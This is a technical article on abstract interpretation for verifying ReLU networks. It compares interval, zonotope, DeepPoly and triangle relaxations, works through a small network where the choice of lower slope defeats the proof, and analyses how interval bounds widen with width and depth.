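# Where abstract interpretation of ReLU networks loses precision, and how the neurons responsible are found

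## ReLU networks, sound bounds and inconclusive proofs

Neural network verification, a branch of formal methods, aims to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region, not only on the inputs tested. Exact reasoning about every input takes too long for most networks of practical size, so verifiers use approximations that may include outputs the network cannot produce but never omit one that it can. A successful run is therefore a proof, while a failed one means either that the requirement is false or that the approximation was too coarse to prove it. The usual remedy for a coarse approximation is to treat some of the network's units exactly and try again. Treating all of them exactly is infeasible in a large network, so it is important to identify where the approximation lost precision and which units were responsible.

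### The network and the property

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer, without loops. Each layer first applies an affine map, z = Wy + b, which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs y and adds a constant, the bias, to each sum. The layer then applies a fixed non-linear function to every component of z. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The input to a ReLU is called its pre-activation. The last layer usually has no ReLU. Afzal (2026) points out in *From Counterexamples to Confidence*, a doctoral thesis on verification, that if no layer had one, the weight matrices would multiply together into a single affine map. Such a network would be trivial to verify but nearly useless, so the difficulty of verification comes entirely from the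 ReLUs.

A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. Most verification work addresses local robustness. A network is locally robust at a correctly classified input x if it assigns the same class to every input within a small distance ε of x. The distance is often the largest change to any single coordinate (the L∞ norm), which makes the region a box.

One of Afzal's examples uses a picture of a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images with 784 pixels each. The network labels the picture correctly. Changing each pixel by up to 0.05, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, gives a box of possible images, and the query is whether the network labels all of them 7. There are too many to test one by one. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, observe that allowing only two values per pixel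 already gives 2^784 images, or about 10^236. The verifier α,β-CROWN showed that the property is false in Afzal's example by finding an image in the box that the network labels 9.

Verifiers restate the question in terms of margins, where a margin is the output for the correct class minus the output for a rival class. With ten digits there are nine margins, one per rival, and the network is robust on the box exactly when all nine are positive for every input in the box. The margins are linear functions of the network's outputs, m(x) = Cf(x), where the row of C for a given rival has +1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. A verifier can therefore append C to the network as one more affine layer. It then computes a lower bound on each margin over the box and checks whether that bound is above zero.

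### Pushing a set through the network

Abstract interpretation is an older theory that software engineers use to check properties of a program without running it. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) credits Gehr, Mirman and colleagues with first applying it to neural networks, in *AI2* (2018). The analysis runs the network once on a whole set of inputs instead of on one input at a time. The true set of values at a layer soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the analysis replaces it with a simpler shape that contains it and passes that shape to the next layer.

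Let a be a description that the computer stores, such as a list of intervals, and let γ(a) be the set of points it describes. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) defines a as a sound abstraction of a set c if c lies inside γ(a). Each operation f in the network has an abstract counterpart f#, called its abstract transformer, which is sound if applying f to any point of γ(a) gives a point inside γ(f#(a)). If the first set contains all the inputs and every transformer is sound, the last set contains all the outputs.

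If the margin is positive everywhere in that last shape, it is positive for every actual output, and the property holds. If the margin is zero or negative somewhere in the shape, the result is inconclusive, because that point may be an actual output or may lie in the part of the shape outside the true output set. *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes this looseness as a drawback of the method.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a genuine counterexample. A single pass of abstract interpretation is sound but incomplete. It returns "unknown" when its bounds do not suffice, even if the property is true (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*). The annual verification competition gives 10 points for a correct answer, zero for a timeout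 or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

Soundness proofs assume real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Singh and colleagues criticised two earlier verifiers as unsound for floating-point numbers and introduced DeepPoly, which accounts for rounding. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, describes its predecessor, DeepZ, which also accounts for rounding.

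### Three cases at a ReLU

Before the analysis can handle a ReLU, it needs pre-activation bounds, an interval [l, u] guaranteed to contain the pre-activation z for every input in the region. These bounds determine which of three cases applies.

If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active and its output y equals z. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive and y = 0. Both are linear functions, which linear bounds can represent exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Its graph over [l, u] bends at zero, so no single linear function matches it, and the analysis has to enclose the graph in a larger region, called the relaxation. Singh and colleagues note in their soundness proof that their ReLU transformer loses precision only in this last case.

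The best linear upper bound for an unstable neuron is the line through the graph's two endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u):

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper bound holds for negative z because the true output is 0 and the line is never below 0 on [l, u]. For z ≥ 0, the bound requires z(u − l) ≤ u(z − l), which simplifies to −lz ≤ −lu. This holds because −l is positive and z ≤ u. The lower bound y ≥ αz is valid for any α between 0 and 1, where α is called the lower slope, because αz is at most 0 for negative z and at most z for z ≥ 0.

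### Four enclosures

The set descriptions in common use differ in how much they retain about the relation between one quantity and another.

Interval analysis keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so it loses all relationships between neurons. At an affine step, it takes the worst case for each term separately. To find the lower bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies positive weights by the lower bounds of their inputs and negative weights by the upper bounds. At a ReLU, it applies the function to both bounds. This is very fast, but on deep networks the bounds often become too wide to be useful.

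A zonotope writes each variable as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* gives the example x₁ = 1 − ½e₁ − ½e₃ and x₂ = 1 + ½e₁ + ½e₂. Each variable ranges over [0, 2], so intervals would bound their sum by [0, 4]. The zonotope gives [1, 3], because e₁ appears in the two variables with opposite signs and cancels. Zonotopes represent affine maps exactly, but not unstable ReLUs, for which the transformer adds a new noise symbol for the unknown error, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. The usual transformer confines y between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), the higher of which is the upper line given above.

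DeepPoly and the closely related CROWN store an interval for each variable, plus a lower and an upper linear bound in terms of earlier variables. For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the line above and the lower bound is y ≥ αz. DeepPoly sets α to 0 when u ≤ −l and to 1 otherwise, choosing the value that leaves the smaller area between the two bounds. A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to improve the final bound. According to Afzal, CROWN and DeepPoly use the same abstraction and differ mainly in implementation, with CROWN written for graphics processors.

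The triangle relaxation keeps both extreme lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, along with the upper line. It is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over [l, u], so no convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter, but theorems show that even this relaxation has limits across a whole network. Afzal uses "triangle approximation" for DeepPoly's pair of lines, which enclose a larger triangle.

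For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75, and the four descriptions compare as follows.

| Description | Constraints on the output y | Area in the (z, y) plane |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 ≤ y ≤ 3 | 12 |
| Zonotope | 0.75z ≤ y ≤ 0.75z + 0.75 | 3 |
| DeepPoly (α = 1) | z ≤ y ≤ 0.75z + 0.75 | 2 |
| Triangle relaxation | y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.75z + 0.75 | 1.5 |

The zonotope and DeepPoly relaxations both allow negative outputs, which no ReLU can produce. For example, at z = −1, DeepPoly's lower line allows y = −1. A variant called the constrained zonotope recovers the triangle by adding back the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z.

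The triangle does best in the table, but it gives each unstable neuron two lower bounds, and these combine in the next layer. A weighted sum that contains p unstable neurons with positive weights has 2^p possible lower bounds, one for every way of choosing, and the number multiplies again in the layer after. Singh and colleagues allow only one lower line per neuron for this reason. A linear-programming solver can handle all the triangles together, but each bound then takes much more computation. Li, Song and Li (2026) also point out, in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, that such solvers typically run on CPUs, while fast verifiers bound thousands of subproblems in parallel on GPUs.

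### Back-substitution

Linear bounds help only if the analysis delays turning them into numbers. To find a lower bound on some quantity, back-substitution starts with an expression for it in terms of the previous layer's variables. It replaces each variable with that variable's linear lower bound if the coefficient is positive, or its linear upper bound if the coefficient is negative. The result is an expression in terms of the layer before, and the procedure repeats until only the network's inputs remain. It then substitutes the endpoints of the input box. To find an upper bound, it swaps the roles of the lower and upper bounds.

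Singh and colleagues demonstrate it on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both lie in [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable, and their outputs satisfy 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1 and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1. The next layer contains z₃ = y₁ + y₂. Since y₁ and y₂ can each be as large as 2, plain intervals give z₃ ≤ 4. Back-substitution gives

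z₃ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 2 = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel because the analysis still records that z₁ and z₂ depend on x₂ in opposite ways. The bound is better but still not tight, since checking the corners of the input box shows that z₃ never exceeds 2.

The same effect determines whether the proof succeeds. The second layer also contains z₄ = y₁ − y₂, which is unstable. The outputs are o₁ = y₃ + y₄ + 1 and o₂ = y₄, where y₃ and y₄ are the ReLU outputs for z₃ and z₄, and the property is o₁ > o₂. The analysis bounds o₁ by [1, 5.5] and o₂ by [0, 2]. Subtracting these intervals gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin o₁ − o₂, which does not prove the property. But if the verifier back-substitutes the expression for the margin itself, y₄ cancels, leaving y₃ + 1. Since z₃ is never negative, y₃ equals z₃ and the margin is at least 1, so the property holds. The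 looseness at y₄ has no effect because the margin does not depend on y₄, and the looseness at y₁ and y₂ does not change the lower bound. The same analysis can fail on another network of the same size.

### The price of exactness

Once the sign of every unstable ReLU's pre-activation is fixed, the network is affine on the inputs that match that pattern of signs, and a linear program can quickly find the smallest margin there. But k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k patterns, which is more than a billion for k = 30, and the networks in Afzal's experiments have between 512 and 11.16 million ReLUs. Not all of these are unstable on a small box, and many patterns match no input. Still, deciding properties of ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete, and every known method for NP-complete problems can take exponential time in the worst case.

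The direct way to make one neuron exact is to split the problem into two cases, one with the added condition z ≥ 0 and the other with z < 0. The chosen ReLU is active in the first case and inactive in the second, so its relaxation error disappears from both. The verifier must then prove the property in both cases.

Branch and bound splits unstable neurons repeatedly. The verifier takes a subproblem from a list and computes a lower bound on its margin with a fast method such as CROWN. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is verified. Otherwise, the verifier searches for a real violation, and if it finds none, it splits another unstable neuron and adds the two halves to the list. Because there are finitely many neurons to split, the procedure is complete if it can solve the fully split cases exactly. It seldom has to split every unstable neuron, because a tight enough bound can verify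 a subproblem while many neurons are still unstable.

How soon splitting completes the proof depends heavily on the choice of neuron. Suppose one loose ReLU is the only reason a bound is negative. Splitting it first completes the proof with two subproblems. If the verifier first splits ten neurons that don't affect the margin, it can end up with 1,024 subproblems, each of which still contains the loose ReLU and needs the same split.

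Some verifiers split the input box by halving the range of one input coordinate. This works well with few inputs but badly with hundreds of pixels, so Li and colleagues, among others, prefer to split neurons.

Exact encoding hands the same case distinction to a solver. For one unstable neuron, a mixed-integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers) contains a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

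y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1 the four constraints force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. If a may also be a fraction, the last two constraints together permit exactly the points below u(z − l)/(u − l), and all four describe the triangle relaxation. The solver's work is to restore the requirement that a be a whole number, and each encoded neuron can double that work. Afzal notes that repairing every neuron, whether by splitting or by exact encoding, makes the problem blow up.

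The strongest current tools combine these techniques. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and adds a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which came second, joins an abstraction of the network to the clause-learning search used in logic solvers. PyRAT, which came third, propagates zonotopes and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks.

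### Refinement from counterexamples

When a bound fails to prove the property, the verifier often also gets an input and values for all the neurons that satisfy every constraint of the relaxed network but violate the property. It can run the real network on that input in almost no time. If the real output also violates the property, the input is a genuine counterexample and the verifier can stop. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious and exists only because some relaxation was too loose.

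Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) turns this into a loop. The verifier builds a coarse abstraction, tries to prove the property, and checks any counterexample against the real system. If the counterexample is spurious, the verifier refines the abstraction and tries again. The method comes from software verification, where tools such as SLAM and BLAST used it on C programs. Afzal applies it to neural networks, with DeepPoly providing the abstraction. A solver looks for values that satisfy all of DeepPoly's linear bounds and the negation of the property. If there are none, the property holds. If the solver finds values that are spurious, the method searches for the neurons whose relaxations allowed them, which Afzal calls marked neurons, and encodes only those neurons exactly in the next round.

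Li and colleagues argue that branch and bound should also run as a loop of this kind. Every subproblem that a verifier fails to close has a point at which the relaxed margin is too low, but the usual rules for choosing the next split use interval widths or estimates of average effect over the whole region, not that point.

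## A four-ReLU network on which the analysis fails

Afzal introduces this kind of refinement with a network of two inputs and four ReLUs, small enough to work through by hand. DeepPoly cannot prove a true property of this network, and all of the error comes from the lower line at one neuron.

The first index of each variable gives its layer, and the second gives its position in that layer. The inputs x₀₁ and x₀₂ both lie in [−1, 1], and all biases are zero.

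| Layer | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1, affine | x₁₁ = x₀₁ − x₀₂ | x₁₂ = x₀₁ + x₀₂ |
| 2, ReLU | x₂₁ = ReLU(x₁₁) | x₂₂ = ReLU(x₁₂) |
| 3, affine | x₃₁ = x₂₁ − x₂₂ | x₃₂ = −0.5x₂₁ + x₂₂ |
| 4, ReLU | x₄₁ = ReLU(x₃₁) | x₄₂ = ReLU(x₃₂) |
| 5, output | x₅₁ = x₄₁ − x₄₂ | x₅₂ = x₄₁ + x₄₂ |

The property is that x₅₁ ≤ x₅₂ for every input in the box. When one output is subtracted from the other, x₄₁ cancels:

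x₅₁ − x₅₂ = (x₄₁ − x₄₂) − (x₄₁ + x₄₂) = −2x₄₂.

A ReLU output is never negative, so this difference is never positive and the property holds. Equivalently, the margin x₅₂ − x₅₁ is 2x₄₂, which is at least 0. This is true whatever the weights of the earlier layers are.

### Bounds at the four ReLUs

The first layer is the same as in the example by Singh and colleagues, with its two neurons in the opposite order. Both pre-activations therefore lie in [−2, 2], and DeepPoly keeps 0 ≤ x₂₁ ≤ 0.5x₁₁ + 1 and 0 ≤ x₂₂ ≤ 0.5x₁₂ + 1. Back-substitution then bounds x₃₂ from both sides:

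x₃₂ ≥ −0.5(0.5x₁₁ + 1) + 0 = −0.25x₁₁ − 0.5 ≥ −1,

x₃₂ ≤ −0.5 · 0 + (0.5x₁₂ + 1) ≤ 2.

The same procedure puts x₃₁ in [−2, 2]. All four ReLUs are unstable.

| ReLU output | Pre-activation bounds | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂₁ | [−2, 2] | 0 | 0.5x₁₁ + 1 |
| x₂₂ | [−2, 2] | 0 | 0.5x₁₂ + 1 |
| x₄₁ | [−2, 2] | 0 | 0.5x₃₁ + 1 |
| x₄₂ | [−1, 2] | x₃₂ | ⅔x₃₂ + ⅔ |

These intervals are as narrow as possible, because every endpoint is attained at a corner of the input box. For instance, x₃₂ is −1 at (1, −1) and 2 at (1, 1). Loose pre-activation bounds therefore cannot explain why the analysis later fails.

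### The back-substitution

To prove the property, DeepPoly needs an upper bound of at most 0 on x₅₁ − x₅₂.

| Upper bound on x₅₁ − x₅₂ | Reason |
|---|---|
| −2x₄₂ | x₄₁ cancels |
| −2x₃₂ | the coefficient of x₄₂ is negative, so its lower line x₄₂ ≥ x₃₂ applies |
| x₂₁ − 2x₂₂ | definition of x₃₂ |
| 0.5x₁₁ + 1 | upper line for x₂₁, lower line for x₂₂ |
| 0.5x₀₁ − 0.5x₀₂ + 1 | definition of x₁₁ |
| 2 | largest value on the input box |

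Le and colleagues give a closed form for the last step. The maximum of a linear expression on a box with half-width ε is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Here the maximum is 1 + 1 · (0.5 + 0.5) = 2.

The proof fails because the analysis gives an upper bound of 2, while the true maximum is 0. Afzal's thesis prints the second-to-last expression as 0.5x₀₁ + 0.5x₀₂ + 1, but the coefficient of x₀₂ should be negative. The error doesn't change the bound, but it moves the input that attains it from (1, −1) to (1, 1), and the correct input reveals the cause of the failure.

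### The lower line at x₄₂

At the input (1, −1), the real network computes x₁₁ = 2, x₁₂ = 0, x₂₁ = 2, x₂₂ = 0 and x₃₂ = −1, so x₄₂ = 0 and both outputs equal 2. The lines back-substitution used for x₂₁ and x₂₂ are exact at this input, since 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2 and the lower line for x₂₂ gives 0. Only the line x₄₂ ≥ x₃₂ is inexact, allowing x₄₂ = −1 when the real value is 0. The coefficient −2 turns this gap of 1 into an error of 2, which is the entire excess. Afzal's counterexample-guided method also marks x₄₂.

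DeepPoly chose that line by its area rule. Singh and colleagues give the area between the two lines as ½u(u − l) for lower slope 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) for slope 1. For a general slope α, integrating the distance between the lines gives

area = ½(u − l)(u − α(u + l)).

The area is linear in α, so unless u = −l its minimum is at one end of the range, and minimizing it never requires a slope between 0 and 1. At x₄₂ the area is 3 − 1.5α, which is half as large at slope 1 as at slope 0, so DeepPoly uses slope 1. At the other three ReLUs u = −l, so the two areas are equal, and DeepPoly uses slope 0.

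Repeating the back-substitution with slope α at x₄₂ gives

x₅₁ − x₅₂ ≤ −2αx₃₂ ≤ 2α.

As α rises from 0 to 1, the area falls from 3 to 1.5 while the bound rises from 0 to 2. The area rule therefore gives the worst slope for this property, and only α = 0 gives a proof. Another reasonable criterion also fails. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) uses a lower line parallel to the upper one, on the grounds that this minimizes the maximum distance from the true function. The slope is then u/(u − l), or ⅔ here, which bounds the difference by 4/3.

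Both criteria depend on the enclosure over all of [−1, 2], but the proof depends only on the lower line, and the point x₃₂ = −1 determines the bound. Slope 0 fits poorly at x₃₂ = 2, where it allows an output of 0 instead of 2, but this error does no harm because the difference is still at most 0.

### Three repairs

Changing the lower slope at x₄₂ to 0 gives x₄₂ ≥ 0, so −2x₄₂ ≤ 0. The proof is complete after one substitution. Methods that optimise the slopes for the final bound, such as α-CROWN, should tend to move this slope towards 0, since every reduction in α improves the bound.

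Keeping both lower lines also works. The constraints x₄₂ ≥ 0 and x₄₂ ≥ x₃₂ give upper bounds of 0 and −2x₃₂ on the difference, and the verifier can use the smaller. Together with the upper line, they form the triangle relaxation, which Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, attribute to Ehlers (2017). Keeping the second lower line takes much more computation in general, but here it adds only one comparison, because x₄₂ is the only ReLU from its layer left in the expression.

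Branch and bound would repair this by splitting x₄₂. If x₃₂ < 0, then x₄₂ = 0 and the difference is 0. If x₃₂ ≥ 0, then x₄₂ = x₃₂ and the difference is −2x₃₂, which is at most 0. To get this second bound, the verifier has to use the condition x₃₂ ≥ 0. If it only replaces the ReLU with x₄₂ = x₃₂ and substitutes back to the inputs, it repeats the same steps as before and gets 2 again.

β-CROWN, a version of CROWN for branch and bound, keeps the condition by means of an adjustable multiplier. When x₃₂ ≥ 0, adding βx₃₂ with β ≥ 0 can only raise an expression, so −2x₃₂ + βx₃₂ is still a valid upper bound on the difference. Setting β = 2 makes it 0.

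Splitting a different neuron leaves the input (1, −1) in one of the two cases, and that case still has a bound of 2 as long as x₄₂ keeps its slope-1 line. For example, splitting x₁₁ proves the case x₁₁ < 0, because x₂₁ is then 0 and x₂₁ − 2x₂₂ cannot be positive, but the bound is still 2 in the case x₁₁ ≥ 0.

### Intervals prove the property

Plain interval analysis gives the same pre-activation bounds as DeepPoly at all four ReLUs, but it puts the output x₄₂ in [0, 2]. If the verifier forms the difference −2x₄₂ before bounding it, it gets [−4, 0], which proves the property. If it bounds the outputs separately, it gets x₅₁ ≤ 2 and x₅₂ ≥ 0, so its upper bound on the difference is 2, which is too large to prove the property.

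Zonotopes also fail. Their parallel lines in the first ReLU layer widen the interval for x₃₂ to [−1.5, 2], so the slope at x₄₂ is 2/3.5 = 4/7. The lower bound on x₄₂ is then −6/7, which gives a bound of 12/7 on the difference.

| Analysis | Upper bound on x₅₁ − x₅₂ |
|---|---|
| DeepPoly, outputs bounded separately | 4 |
| DeepPoly, difference formed first | 2 |
| Intervals, outputs bounded separately | 2 |
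| Zonotopes, difference formed first | 1.71 |
| Intervals, difference formed first | 0 |

A more detailed set description therefore does not give a better answer to every query. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) makes this point about a single ReLU. The zonotope encloses less area than the interval, but neither contains the other, because only the zonotope allows negative outputs.

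DeepPoly also stores an interval for every variable, but the lower bound it stores for x₄₂ is −1. It therefore can't fall back on x₄₂ ≥ 0, even though that bound holds for the real neuron. The stored bound is −1 because the slope-1 line allows that value, and Singh and colleagues require each stored interval to contain every value that the two lines allow. This condition keeps their transformers efficient.

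*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes a GPU version of DeepPoly that computes a candidate bound at every layer during back-substitution by inserting the stored intervals. Stopping early does not help here, because the expressions −2x₄₂, −2x₃₂, x₂₁ − 2x₂₂ and 0.5x₁₁ + 1 all give a candidate of 2. If the verifier stored 0 as the lower bound for x₄₂, the first candidate would prove the property.

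### The area rule on trained networks

The same reversal occurs in networks of practical size. Lyu, Guo and colleagues studied image classifiers trained with interval bounds in the objective (*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, 2021). Other researchers had found that CROWN, usually much tighter than intervals, gave very loose bounds on such networks.

Lyu and colleagues showed that interval analysis is a special case of CROWN in which both lines at every neuron are horizontal. For an unstable ReLU, the lower horizontal line is y = 0. CROWN can use y = x instead, which is lower at every negative pre-activation, so its bounds can be looser than those from interval analysis. Lyu and colleagues also proved that CROWN is always at least as tight as interval analysis if its lines are nowhere looser than the horizontal ones. For an unstable ReLU, the only lower line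 that meets this condition is y = 0.

They tested this on an interval-trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. Verified error is the percentage of images for which the verifier cannot guarantee the correct class. It was 70.10% with intervals. CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and back-substitution only for the output, gave 85.66% with the area rule and 70.01% with slope 0. Their faster variant of CROWN, which substitutes back only one layer at a time, gave 100% with the area rule and 70.05% with slope 0. Its average lower bound on the margin with the area rule was about −246,000, against 2.13 for intervals. They did not test full CROWN on this network because it needed more memory than their GPU had.

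On a normally trained MNIST classifier, however, the area rule usually gave tighter bounds than slope 0, so setting every slope to 0 is not a general remedy either. Lyu and colleagues call the area argument an intuition without a guarantee. Training also affects the comparison by changing how many neurons are unstable. In the interval-trained network most neurons are inactive, so the lines coincide and there is little to gain, while more than 95% of the neurons in a normally trained network are unstable.

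### Gap, choice of line and correlation

The network also makes it possible to tell apart several sources of loss. A relaxation gap is unavoidable whenever a convex set has to enclose an unstable ReLU. For the upper line, the gap at pre-activation z is u(z − l)/(u − l) when z is negative, which grows as z approaches 0. For positive z, subtracting the true output z leaves −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks as z increases. The largest gap is therefore at z = 0:

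largest gap = −lu/(u − l).

The triangle relaxation has corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its base along the horizontal axis has length −l and its height is u, so its area is −lu/2.

For x₄₂ the largest gap is ⅔ and the area is 1. For each of the other three ReLUs, the largest gap is 1 and the area is 2. By either measure x₄₂ is the least imprecise neuron in the network, yet it causes the whole failure. The first formula measures the upper line's gap, but the bound on the difference does not use the upper line at x₄₂.

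The analysis went wrong at x₄₂ in its choice of lower line. Both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z are valid, and the triangle that uses both is tight enough for the proof. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) proves that for given slopes, raising a lower line or lowering an upper one never makes CROWN's bounds worse. That doesn't settle the choice here, because the lines of slope 0 and slope 1 cross at z = 0. Neither is tighter everywhere, and which one helps depends on the rest of the calculation.

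Lost correlation between neurons, which Afzal gives as another reason for DeepPoly's failure, does not explain the failed proof. Separate intervals do lose some correlation. For example, x₁₂ = 2 is possible only when both inputs are 1, which forces x₁₁ = 0, but the intervals don't record this. They allow a square of area 16 in the (x₁₁, x₁₂) plane, while the reachable pairs fill only the diamond |x₁₁| + |x₁₂| ≤ 2, which has area 8. However, at the input (1, −1), setting x₄₂ to −1 and every other neuron to its real value satisfies all of DeepPoly's linear constraints at once. A solver that handles those constraints jointly, and so preserves every correlation they contain, still finds a maximum of 2.

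Correlation does matter for the query x₂₁ + x₂₂ ≤ 2. This sum is z₃ from the earlier back-substitution example. It never exceeds 2, but DeepPoly proves only that it is at most 3. Neither neuron has a better upper line, and keeping both lower lines doesn't help because the bound uses only upper lines. At the input (1, 0), both real outputs are 1, but each upper line allows 1.5, for a total of 3. According to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), single-neuron methods don't account for dependencies between neurons.

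The alternative, described in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), is to enclose several ReLUs of a layer together in the smallest convex set that contains their joint inputs and outputs. For this pair, the sum x₂₁ + x₂₂ is a convex function of the inputs and equals 1 + x₀₁ at all four corners of the box, so it cannot exceed 1 + x₀₁ anywhere in the box. This gives the exact bound of 2.

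Splitting only one of the neurons does not prove this query. In the case x₁₁ ≥ 0, x₂₁ becomes exact and equals 2 at the input (1, −1), but the upper line for x₂₂ still allows 1 there, so the bound stays at 3. The verifier has to split both neurons, whereas splitting x₄₂ alone was enough for the original property.

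## How a local error reaches the output

In the four-ReLU network, a gap of 1 at x₄₂ became an error of 2 in the margin, because the margin is 2x₄₂. In a deeper network, an error from an early layer can grow, shrink or partly cancel as it passes through the later layers to the margin. Interval analysis and back-substitution propagate it by different rules.

### Rotating a box

Interval analysis describes the values at a layer by a box with centre c and radius r, where rⱼ is half the box's width in coordinate j. An affine layer with weights W and bias b moves the centre to Wc + b. A change of up to rⱼ in coordinate j changes output i by at most |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, and in the worst case these changes to the output all have the same sign. The new radius is therefore |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of W's entries.

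For a single layer, the computed box is the smallest one that contains the true set of outputs. But the analysis of the next layer starts from the whole box, including corners that no input reaches.

Rotating a square twice by 45 degrees is a simple example of the effect. Each rotation maps (x₁, x₂) to ((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2), so all four weights have absolute value 1/√2. The first rotation turns a square of radius 1 into a tilted square of the same size, and the box around it has radius 2/√2 = √2. The second rotation makes the true square upright again, so a box of radius 1 would contain it. Interval analysis rotates the larger box and computes a radius of 2.

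After ten such layers, the box has radius (√2)¹⁰ = 32. The true set is the original square, with radius 1, because the ten rotations add up to 450 degrees, a full turn and a quarter. The network is entirely linear, and each step used the tightest possible box.

This growth is called the wrapping effect, which numerical analysts knew from differential equations long before anyone verified neural networks. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) illustrates it with the same rotation.

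The box grows because intervals forget signs. Over two rotations, x₁ reaches the first output along two paths, one with weight ½ and one with weight −½. The paths cancel, so the output does not depend on x₁ at all, but interval analysis adds ½ and ½. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general rule for a network of L linear layers on a box of radius ε:

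smallest box: |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε,

interval analysis: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε.

The first formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so paths of opposite sign can cancel. With two layers, the formulas agree on every box only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. This condition is severe because, when it holds and no weight is zero, the signs in one row and one column of the d × d product matrix determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely.

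Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, derive a matching condition for recurrent models, which repeatedly update a stored state. One of their examples rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by a factor of about 0.85 and adds an input of size at most ε. The true state stays within about 4.7ε of zero. But the absolute values in each row of the update matrix sum to 1.2, so the box radius after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which exceeds 22,000ε at step 50. Bounding the state with disks avoids the problem here, because a rotated disk is still a disk.

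In higher dimensions, the box grows more per layer. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) studies random orthogonal layers, which preserve all lengths as a rotation does. In n dimensions, each layer multiplies the box radius by about √(2n/π). For n = 100 this is about 8, so four layers multiply the radius by about 4,000. The smallest box around the true result has only about 8 times the original radius, because a product of orthogonal maps is itself orthogonal.

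They also measured the effect on trained image classifiers, comparing intervals with affine arithmetic, which stores sets as zonotopes and computes affine layers exactly. They ran each network on 1,000 random points from the input box to estimate the true output range from below. On medium and large convolutional networks for MNIST, affine arithmetic gave ranges close to the sampled ones. Intervals gave much wider ranges, and even for moderate perturbations the bounds on a class probability often ran from 0 to 1. The true range lies between the sampled range and the affine one, so most of the extra width came from interval arithmetic rather than from the networks.

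### Tightness, width and depth

Mao and colleagues measure the loss of precision by propagation tightness τ, the radius of the smallest box that contains the true outputs divided by the radius of the box from interval analysis. A value of 1 means that interval analysis gives the smallest box. For the ten rotations, τ is 1/32.

For two linear layers with random weights, τ depends on the width d of the hidden layer between them. Each input reaches each output along d paths, and the weight of a path is the product of two random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative. If all the weights are standard normal, the absolute values of the d products sum to 2d/π on average. The products themselves largely cancel, and the absolute value of their sum averages only about √(2d/π). The ratio is

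τ ≈ √(π/(2d)),

which is 0.056 for d = 500. (Mao and colleagues define τ for random networks as a ratio of average radii.) Making all the weights smaller does not help, since both radii shrink together.

Depth reduces precision more than width does. Mao and colleagues prove that, for a network of L layers, the tightness τ is at most the two-layer value for the narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. Six layers of width 500 with random weights therefore give boxes at least 5,600 times too wide.

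ReLUs change this result only modestly. About half of the hidden neurons are inactive at a given input, so half of the paths disappear, and replacing d by d/2 in the formula raises τ by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.414. In simulations the factor was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. Tests on untrained seven-layer ReLU networks also confirmed that tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

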